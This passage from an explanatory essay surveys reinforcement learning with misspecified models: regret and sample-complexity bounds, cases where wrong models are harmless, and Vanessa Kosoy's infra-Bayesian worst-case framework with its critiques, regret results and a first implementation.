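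Their bound makes this precise. Let ε be the model's average prediction error on the training distribution. For a policy π, let c(π) be the largest factor by which π visits any state and action more often than the training data do. If the planner finds the best policy π̂ in the model, its true cost exceeds that of any other policy π′ by at most

½ (c(π̂) + c(π′)) × H × ε.

If costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, then H = γ/(1 − γ)² = 90 and no policy can have a total cost above 10. With ε = 0.001 and both factors equal to 1, the bound is 0.09. But if π̂ spends 5 per cent of its time on a state and action that make up 0.01 per cent of the data, c(π̂) is at least 500. The bound then rises to at least 22.5, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum total cost.

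Planning makes such a mismatch likely. Where data are scarce, the model may overestimate the penalty in some places and underestimate it in others. The planner steers towards places where the predicted penalty is low, so it selects the underestimates, which do the most harm. An agent that kept learning would discover these errors when it reached those places, but this one fits its model only once.

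Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to repeat the process. In each round, they collect half of the new data from the original exploration distribution and half by running the current policy, refit the model to all the data so far, and plan again. This removes the factor c(π̂) from the bound, but c(π′) remains because no method can compete with policies whose states it rarely sees. The remaining error is that of the best available model on the combined data. The method finds a good policy if this error is small; otherwise, no model in the class fits, and the engineers know that they need a better class. Keeping half of the data exploratory matters because a model could otherwise fit the current policy's data well and fit the rest poorly.

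They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in heavy noise, and its controls took effect after a delay that the model could not represent. The method learned to hover with all three exploration distributions they tried, while fitting the model to a single distribution worked with only one of them. The method also eventually did better than the expert controller that had supplied some of the data. A simulated helicopter can start again after a crash, but the method offers no protection against traps, because it has to run each flawed policy to find its flaws.

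### Small errors and long searches

A model that is slightly wrong everywhere can also greatly increase the amount of data an agent needs. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) study agents that estimate the value of actions as a linear function of d given features. Suppose such a function can approximate the values of all policies to within a constant times √(H/d), where H is now the number of steps in a task. For ten steps and a thousand features, √(H/d) is 0.1. In the worst case, the agent still needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with H to find a nearly optimal policy, even if it knows exactly how its actions change the state and only the rewards are unknown.

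*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) reduces the argument to a bandit problem. Suppose there are a million levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. Each lever is described by d numbers, and a linear model predicts its reward by multiplying these numbers by d coefficients and adding the results. When d is about 11,000, the descriptions can be different enough that, whichever lever gives the reward, some set of coefficients predicts 1 for that lever and a value within 0.1 of 0 for every other lever.

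If the linear model were exactly right, about 11,000 well-chosen pulls would be enough to determine the coefficients and identify the best lever. If the model can be off by up to 0.1, any of the million levers could still be the best, and the agent needs about 500,000 pulls on average to find it. Doubling the length of the descriptions makes room for a trillion levers.

If someone else pulls levers at random, a predictor that always forecasts 0 is wrong only about once in a million pulls. Supervised learning has low error in such cases because it averages error over the levers in the data, but the agent needs to know about the one lever that almost never appears there. Du and colleagues similarly explain that the agent doesn't know which distribution its predictions should be accurate on.

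An agent that already knew that exactly one of a million levers gives a reward would need just as many pulls. The slight error therefore does harm by making the linear assumption useless for deciding where to search, not by leading the agent to a false conclusion.

The harm from misspecification depends on how close to the best action the agent must get. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a model with d features is accurate to within ε, an agent can find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best by trying a small set of well-chosen actions. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, it needs roughly 630 trials to get within 0.31 of the best action, whether there are a thousand actions or a trillion. With ε = 0.001, the same number of trials gets it within 0.031. The agent's loss can exceed the model's error by a factor of order √d, which doesn't appear in the corresponding result for prediction.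 In a bandit with noisy rewards, this loss can recur at every step, so more data don't remove it.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reconcile the negative result with earlier work that found similar problems tractable. That work relied on the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many actions an agent may have to try before it can predict the results of the rest. Both replies accept the lower bound, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that both show how closely it can be matched, so the disagreement is about how to interpret it. A representation with a small error is useful if that error is small compared with 1/√d, but may be worthless otherwise.

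Du and colleagues left open whether the problem would go away if the best policy's values were exactly linear in the features. Weisz and colleagues showed in 2020 that it would not. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly Realizable MDP with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021), Wang, Wang and Kakade proved an exponential lower bound that holds even when the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed margin. Approximation error is therefore one source of the difficulty, but an agent can face the same difficulty when there is no approximation error.

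### When a wrong model does no harm

An agent needs its model only to choose actions, so a false model does no harm if it ranks the actions correctly. Suppose lever A always gives 0.6, and lever B gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A bird considers only two values for B's probability, 0.65 and 0.9. Both make B the better lever, so the bird always pulls B, which is optimal. As a predictor, though, it never gets B's probability right, and it loses about 5.6 nats more per thousand pulls than a predictor that knows the true probability. This extra loss grows without bound while the bird loses no reward, which reverses the usual contrast between predictors and agents.

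Even an agent whose ranking depends on what it learns can end up acting optimally. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker chooses how much effort to make. The worker's income tax is progressive, but the worker believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. Suppose the tax on an income of z is 0.1z², and an effort of x brings in an average income of x at a cost of 0.1x². The best effort is then 2.5, where the marginal tax rate is 50 per cent.

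A worker who fits a straight line to past tax bills, with any intercept, learns a slope of 50 per cent at this effort and has no reason to change effort. A worker who assumes that tax is proportional to income learns the average rate, which is half the marginal rate, and settles on an effort of 3.33. This worker's payoff is 1.11 instead of 1.25, leaving aside a constant that depends on the random variation in income. Both workers wrongly believe that the marginal rate is the same at every income, but the first worker's line can match the true schedule's slope at the income where the worker ends up.

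Heidhues and colleagues find that their overconfident agent's long-run action is optimal, whatever its ability and its error, only if output depends on ability and the unknown fact through a single combined quantity. For instance, a team's output may depend on the agent's effort and on the team's total ability. An agent that overrates itself by 9 then underrates its teammates by 9, gets the total right and chooses the right effort. The two errors cancel because the data can't separate the agent's ability from its teammates' ability, which statisticians would usually count as a drawback.

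Small errors are also harmless in some simple problems. In the two-hypothesis model of Fudenberg and colleagues, beliefs converge if one hypothesis is at least as close to the truth as the other for every action. If the true profits are close to those under one hypothesis, and equal to them for actions that reveal nothing, a patient agent comes to believe that hypothesis. It then chooses the best action, unless the difference in profits is large enough to change which action is best.

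A wrong model can even be an advantage when there are other players. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) compares how well agents with different models do in games against each other. It identifies environments in which agents with a correct model are vulnerable to invaders with a wrong one, but only if the wrong model leaves the invaders something to learn. Such invaders draw different conclusions from different games, so their mistaken beliefs can lead to a useful response in each, which a single fixed false belief could not do. The benefit comes from how opponents behave towards the invaders, so the result gives no reason to expect the same benefit for a lone agent in an environment that doesn't respond to its beliefs.

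## How does Vanessa Kosoy's work build on this difference?

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that could let researchers prove that an AI system will behave as intended. Such a proof needs a guarantee that holds in the world the system is actually in, which AIXI doesn't offer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) explains that AIXI does well on average over a large collection of possible worlds, but there is only one real world, and it may not be in the collection.

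### Three obstacles to a guarantee

In 2018 Kosoy listed several flaws of AIXI, including traps and irreflexivity as separate items. Traps make the class of all computable environments impossible to learn, as the panel with two buttons showed. Irreflexivity means an agent can't contain a full model of a world at least as complex as itself. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the real world contains the agent and much else. A perfect model of itself would also lead to a paradox, because the agent could look up its next action and then do something different.

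*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds an obstacle that remains even without traps. An agent sits at a terminal and gets a reward only after typing the right password. A wrong password only sends it back to the start. If the password has 20 bits and all passwords are equally likely, the true hypothesis has a prior weight w of about one in a million. A predictor that watches someone else type passwords loses at most 20 bits, while an agent that tries the passwords one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average. As in the earlier contrast, the predictor's loss scales with ln(1/w) and the agent's number of attempts scales with 1/w.

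Kosoy regards traps and passwords as problems with how theorists define guarantees. No agent could do better in these cases, so the standard has to change. Non-realizability, however, might be a fault in the agent.

Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to try to fix the problems that misspecified priors cause for agents. They started from the observation that theorists have many guarantees for classification and for forecasts scored round by round that hold even if no hypothesis is true. They found few such guarantees for reinforcement learning, where the agent must plan ahead. For passive Bayesian forecasting, the best result they found was Shalizi's, which requires ergodicity.

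One reader questioned whether irreflexivity matters for learning, giving the example of a learner that must find out which of two functions a machine computes. One function gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart with a single query. It submits a network of n points that are all connected, for which the first function gives n and the second gives 1. Someone replying under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

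### Two meanings of "dogmatic"

In a 2021 interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". All their hypotheses are simple enough to compute with, so they give probability one to the world being that simple. This belief is false, but no evidence can change it because none of their hypotheses contradicts it.

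A single rewarded departure from the favoured policy would refute Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, whereas no behaviour would refute dogma in Kosoy's sense, which affects predictors as well as agents. Kosoy had discussed Leike and Hutter's problem in 2018 under the name "Bayesian paranoia", giving the example of an agent that never lifts its left arm because it suspects that doing so leads to hell.

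Matolcsi's critical essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses "dogmatic" in a third sense. There, a prior is non-dogmatic if it gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is non-dogmatic in this sense.

Kosoy also told Filan that a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth has no guarantees unless the world is ergodic. This claim is too strong for predictors, because the ln(1/w) bound relative to the best hypothesis holds on every sequence. Agents have no such bound on lost reward, so Kosoy's criticism applies more strongly to them.

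### Hypotheses that leave something open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, an endless sequence might have zeros for all its even-numbered bits and odd-numbered bits that follow no computable rule. No computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are certain to be zero. The true source belongs to this set, however complicated the odd bits are.

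The agent doesn't assign probabilities within the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that gives no basis for choosing probabilities. The agent instead judges each policy by its worst case. If Φ is a set of environments, the value of a policy π in Φ is

V(π, Φ) = min over μ in Φ of V(π, μ).

Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst environment. The sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. Including the mixtures doesn't change a policy's worst case, because its value in a mixture is an average of its values in the members.

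The seller with three prices, from the example of Fudenberg and colleagues, shows how this can help. The patient Bayesian seller switched between the two outer prices and earned −1.3. Suppose an infra-Bayesian seller has a single hypothesis, under which the profit at each price can lie anywhere between the predictions of "low" and "high", give or take 0.3. At each outer price, one prediction is 1 and the other is −3, so the worst case is −3.3. At the middle price, both predictions are 0, so the worst case is −0.3. The infra-Bayesian seller therefore charges the middle price and earns −0.3, which is the guaranteed minimum.

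The same caution would be expensive if "low" were true. The best price would then bring in 1, and a seller with only this broad set would stay at the middle price and earn 0 forever. To avoid such losses, the agent needs narrower sets as well. It has a prior over sets, and chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ w(Φ) V(π, Φ).

The agent thus averages over hypotheses as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst only within each one. It also learns which hypotheses fit the data. For example, suppose it earns 1 for each correct guess about a coin toss, and its only hypothesis allows every possible bias. It can guarantee an average of only 0.5, by guessing at random, even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten. If the prior also includes the hypothesis that heads has a probability of at least 0.9 on every toss, an agent that learns this hypothesis will earn at least 0.9 on average, even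 if the exact probability varies from toss to toss.

A policy's regret in Φ is now the best worst-case value any policy achieves in Φ, minus the policy's own worst-case value there. As with environments, a class is learnable if this regret can be made to go to zero for every set in the class as γ approaches one. If the true environment belongs to a set in a learnable class, an agent that learns the class will eventually earn at least nearly as much as the best guarantee for that set. If it belongs to several such sets, the highest of their guarantees applies.

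Matolcsi reports that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits whatever the odd bits do, so the even-bits example doesn't itself show that Bayesian prediction fails. If the even bits are random with a fixed probability instead of constant, nobody knows whether it learns that probability. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accordingly lists simplicity priors as another possible way to handle non-realizability, and names similar results for agents as a research direction.

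### The bet against Omega

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which worst-case reasoning prevents a loss. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is yes with probability one half, independently of the other. Omega asks a player one of the questions, and the player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

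Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of bet has no effect on the true answer. He therefore expects to win half the time and to gain

0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05

per round, so he bets. But Omega knows both answers and can predict how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong. Bob's true average is

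0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

per round. After a hundred rounds he has lost 47.5 on average, although he expected to gain 5.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the probabilities of the answers but has no fixed view of how Omega chooses the question. Her hypothesis is a set that contains every possible way of choosing. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, the worst case in the set is an Omega who asks about a false statement whenever there is one, which gives her an average payoff of −0.475. Every other pair of bets has the same worst-case payoff. Betting on only one of the questions is slightly worse, with an average of −0.5, because Omega could choose to ask that question only when she would get it wrong. Ingrid therefore refuses to bet, which guarantees a payoff of 0.

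Bob could also stop losing if he gave up the assumption that his bets don't affect the answers. He would then have to hold the odd belief that betting yes tends to make the answer no.

The result also depends on Omega being able to predict the bets. If Ingrid could base her bets on a coin toss that Omega can't foresee, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked. Her worst case would be a gain of 0.05, so she would accept. The coin would help Bob too, but he has no reason to use it, since he thinks every bet is worth 0.05. Kosoy and Appel don't allow agents such a coin by default, because it would have to be a part of the world that nothing else in the world could ever observe.

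### Updating without changing plans

Worst-case reasoning complicates learning because an agent that simply applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. In Kosoy and Appel's example, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

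Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Always saying "tails" has the best worst case of any plan that doesn't involve randomising. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what it can still earn, "heads" is worth 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while "tails" is worth 0 and 1. Both answers now have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

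The agent can avoid this problem by remembering what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That possibility contributed 0.5 to the plan's value in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts included, the worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent still prefers "tails".

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of a set as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor and b a constant. After an observation L, the pair becomes

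(λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The first part keeps only the histories that fit L. The second part adds the expected reward from the histories that don't fit L, where g is the total reward of a history. The rule then rescales the whole set. If every set has a single member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

An infra-Bayesian update therefore depends, as Kosoy pointed out to Filan, on the agent's rewards and on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently, while a Bayesian predictor's update depends on neither.

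### Which part of the problem does this solve?

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for priors that exclude the truth, and it doesn't help when a prior includes the truth but gives it too little weight. An ordinary hypothesis is a set containing one environment, and an infra-Bayesian whose hypotheses are all of this kind behaves exactly like a Bayesian. The bird that gives the good lever a weight of 0.05 therefore still refuses to try it at γ = 0.9. Hutter's argument about average regret also applies to sets of environments, and it leads to the same factor of 1/w. A small weight on a useful set can therefore increase regret as much as a small weight on the true environment.

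The dogmatic prior remains a problem for the same reason. One reply under the 2020 introduction describes a prior whose hypotheses each have the form "follow this exact sequence of actions or be doomed". If following the sequence earns 1 and any departure earns 0, the value of each sequence equals the weight of its hypothesis. The agent therefore follows the sequence with the largest weight, and the reply concedes that AIXI would do the same.

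But the agent ignores hypotheses under which nothing it does matters. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen. Every policy's worst case is then a reward of zero, so this hypothesis adds the same amount to each policy's value and can't affect which one the agent chooses.

Kosoy has called infra-Bayesianism orthogonal to the problem of traps, at least to a first approximation. The learnability theorems need environments where the agent can undo its mistakes. If the two worlds with the heaven and hell buttons are separate hypotheses, the class is still unlearnable. Putting both worlds into one set makes the class learnable, but this doesn't help the agent. Each button leads to hell in one of the two worlds, so without a private coin no policy can guarantee more than zero. Every policy then has zero regret, including one that presses neither button and goes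 to hell for certain.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also prepares for the worst case in a set of hypotheses, but it does so to avoid traps, and they assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Appel don't make that assumption, but their guarantees require an environment without traps. Kosoy thought it might be possible to combine the two approaches. Kosoy's own proposal for handling traps is to use an advisor, as in delegative reinforcement learning.

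### How strong are the guarantees?

Matolcsi calls the general guarantees currently provable for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. The positive results cover two kinds of problem. In the first, each action has a set of possible distributions over what the agent observes next, and earlier actions have no effect. The agent can learn any class of such problems by mostly choosing the action with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often. Murphy can't keep an action's long-run average below its guaranteed value, so the agent's own long-run average will be at least the best guaranteed value. Kosoy proved the second result, which covers worlds with finitely many hidden states, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

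The weakness is that a policy can have low regret under every hypothesis and still behave absurdly in the real world. Suppose a classical agent has two actions, one always worse than the other, and observes zeros and ones that don't depend on its actions. Its hypotheses all treat the observations as independent draws. One policy chooses the worse action for as long as the observations strictly alternate, and the better action ever after. This policy has low regret because under any of the hypotheses the alternation soon breaks, after about two steps on average if zeros and ones are equally likely. But if the real observations alternate forever, the agent chooses the worse action forever.

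Replacing the hypotheses with sets doesn't necessarily rule out this policy. Suppose the agent loses 3 when it observes a one and 1 when it chooses the worse action, and Murphy may choose any observations. If Murphy alternates zeros and ones, the agent loses an average of 1.5 per step from the observations and 1 from choosing the worse action, for a total of 2.5. But Murphy can do more damage by showing only ones, which makes the agent lose 3 per step. A sensible policy has the same worst case, so this policy has no regret.

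A richer class of sets can rule out such a flaw. Matolcsi considers a sequence with ones at the square-free positions, meaning those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. No hypothesis with finitely many states predicts this sequence exactly, so a classical agent with only such hypotheses may have a policy that fails on it. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that says the bits at multiples of 4 or 9 are zero and leaves the rest open. Under this hypothesis, Murphy can show ones at two thirds of the positions. The square-free sequence has ones at about 61 per cent. With the same losses, showing it reduces the agent's loss by only about 0.18 per step, but triggers a mistake that adds a loss of 1. Murphy would therefore show the square-free sequence, so a policy that fails on it has high regret. A rough description of the world is enough to rule out the flaw here,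 but nobody has shown which rough descriptions are enough in general.

Matolcsi's example of a hot stove shows what happens when the world is better than the agent's hypotheses allow. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, which together are worth more to it than avoiding a burn. It has already received more than its best guarantee, so it can touch the stove and still meet that guarantee. One could add hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world can be on average. But any fixed averaging period may be too short, and averaging over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis depend on γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow.

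Kosoy replied to Matolcsi that an agent has to explore, and that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. Kosoy then looked for a stronger standard that would rule out the pointless burn, and first proposed requiring convergence to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. Kosoy soon withdrew this proposal, because two hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can both be true of the same world without any single policy being optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because with a rich enough prior there is always some way in which doing so might help.

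### Why assume the worst?

Several readers of the 2020 introduction doubted that worst-case reasoning was the right choice. One pointed out that in the worst case a person has a stroke within seconds, and nobody plans for that. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. Its prior can include a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds.

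Another reader saw nothing in the theory that requires worst-case reasoning, and suggested that best-case reasoning might work as well. Kosoy answered that the worst case provides a guarantee. If the true environment is in the set, the agent earns at least its worst-case value. The best-case value provides no such guarantee. This is a good reason for anyone who wants a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the resulting agent earns more in typical worlds, as the example of the seller at the middle price illustrates.

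*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth's informal account of research with Hutter, arrives at worst-case values by a different route. Solomonoff's prior includes programs that eventually stop producing output. After any string, the probabilities that the next bit is a zero or a one therefore add up to less than one, which makes the prior a semimeasure. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth proposes interpreting it as the absence of a prediction.

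Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.5 to a one and 0.3 to a zero, so 0.2 is missing. The true probability of a one can then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. If a one earns 1 and a zero earns nothing, the worst-case value is 0.5. Similarly, for whole histories, when rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst-case value over all the ways to fill in the missing probability equals a value that AIXI theorists already use, in which rewards stop when the history ends. With this definition of value, AIXI already reasons about the worst case to some extent.

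Wyeth nevertheless sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism. One can also divide the missing probability among the programs that do make predictions. This normalised version of Solomonoff's prior learns the even bits in the earlier example, which the original version fails to do. So recognising that a prior is imprecise isn't enough to produce good predictions, and treating the gap more optimistically can work better. One reader defended some pessimism, arguing that an agent can't steer what it doesn't understand, so those parts of the world will probably turn out worse for it than the parts it controls.

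### Regret bounds and a first implementation

Learnability describes the limit and doesn't indicate how long learning takes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies the speed of learning in bandit problems. Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions over outcomes. In every round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the most it could guarantee if it knew the sets.

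The benchmark is the ordinary bandit problem, in which each arm has a single distribution. A standard algorithm called UCB gives every arm an optimistic estimate, its average reward plus an allowance that shrinks as the agent tries it more often, and picks the arm with the highest estimate. With rewards between −1 and 1, K arms and N rounds, its expected regret is at most

8√(KN ln N) + 3K.

For two arms and a million rounds, this bound on total regret is about 42,000, or 0.042 per round. If the better arm is ahead by 0.5 on average, a second bound limits total regret to about 890. In the same setting of two arms and a million rounds, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least 141.

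Kosoy builds on UCB to design an algorithm for arms with sets of distributions, and proves an upper bound on its regret for certain natural classes of hypotheses and lower bounds for special cases. Matolcsi, who knew of the work before it was published, described the bounds as similar to those for ordinary bandits. Kosoy's setting includes ordinary linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of D features of the arm. Every algorithm for linear bandits has a worst-case regret of at least order D√N, so the same is true in Kosoy's more general setting.

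Low regret means less here than in an ordinary bandit, because the agent is measured against a weaker benchmark. Suppose lever A always gives 0.6, and an adversary chooses lever B's average reward, anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent can guarantee at most 0.6, so one that always pulls A has no regret, even if B gives 0.9 every time. With only two levers, older algorithms for adversarial bandits do better. They need no hypotheses, and their regret against the best single lever in hindsight grows only like √N, so they would end up earning close to 0.9 per pull. Treating every policy as a lever would extend this method to larger problems, but Kosoy dismisses that approach as blind trial and error. Sets of distributions should help when there are too many policies to try and a partial description of the world can narrow the search.

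In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the regret bounds to a framework that also covers reinforcement learning with finitely many states. They did not consider whether the algorithms could run in a reasonable time.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which earlier actions don't change the situation. A convex set has infinitely many members, but only its corners can determine the worst case, so the program stores and updates just those. In a bandit with Knightian uncertainty, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learners.

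They also tested it on Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Kosoy's treatment, the agent leaves the prediction open but counts any outcome in which the predictor is wrong as infinitely good. The worst case therefore always has a correct prediction, so taking one box is worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000. Aryal and colleagues' agent took only the opaque box, while agents that followed classical decision theories did worse.

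The bandit experiment scores agents on their worst-case performance, which only the infra-Bayesian agent is designed to optimise. It shows that the method can run and works as intended. Actions have no lasting effects in these problems, so the experiments involve no traps and none of the long-term planning that makes non-realizability so difficult in reinforcement learning.
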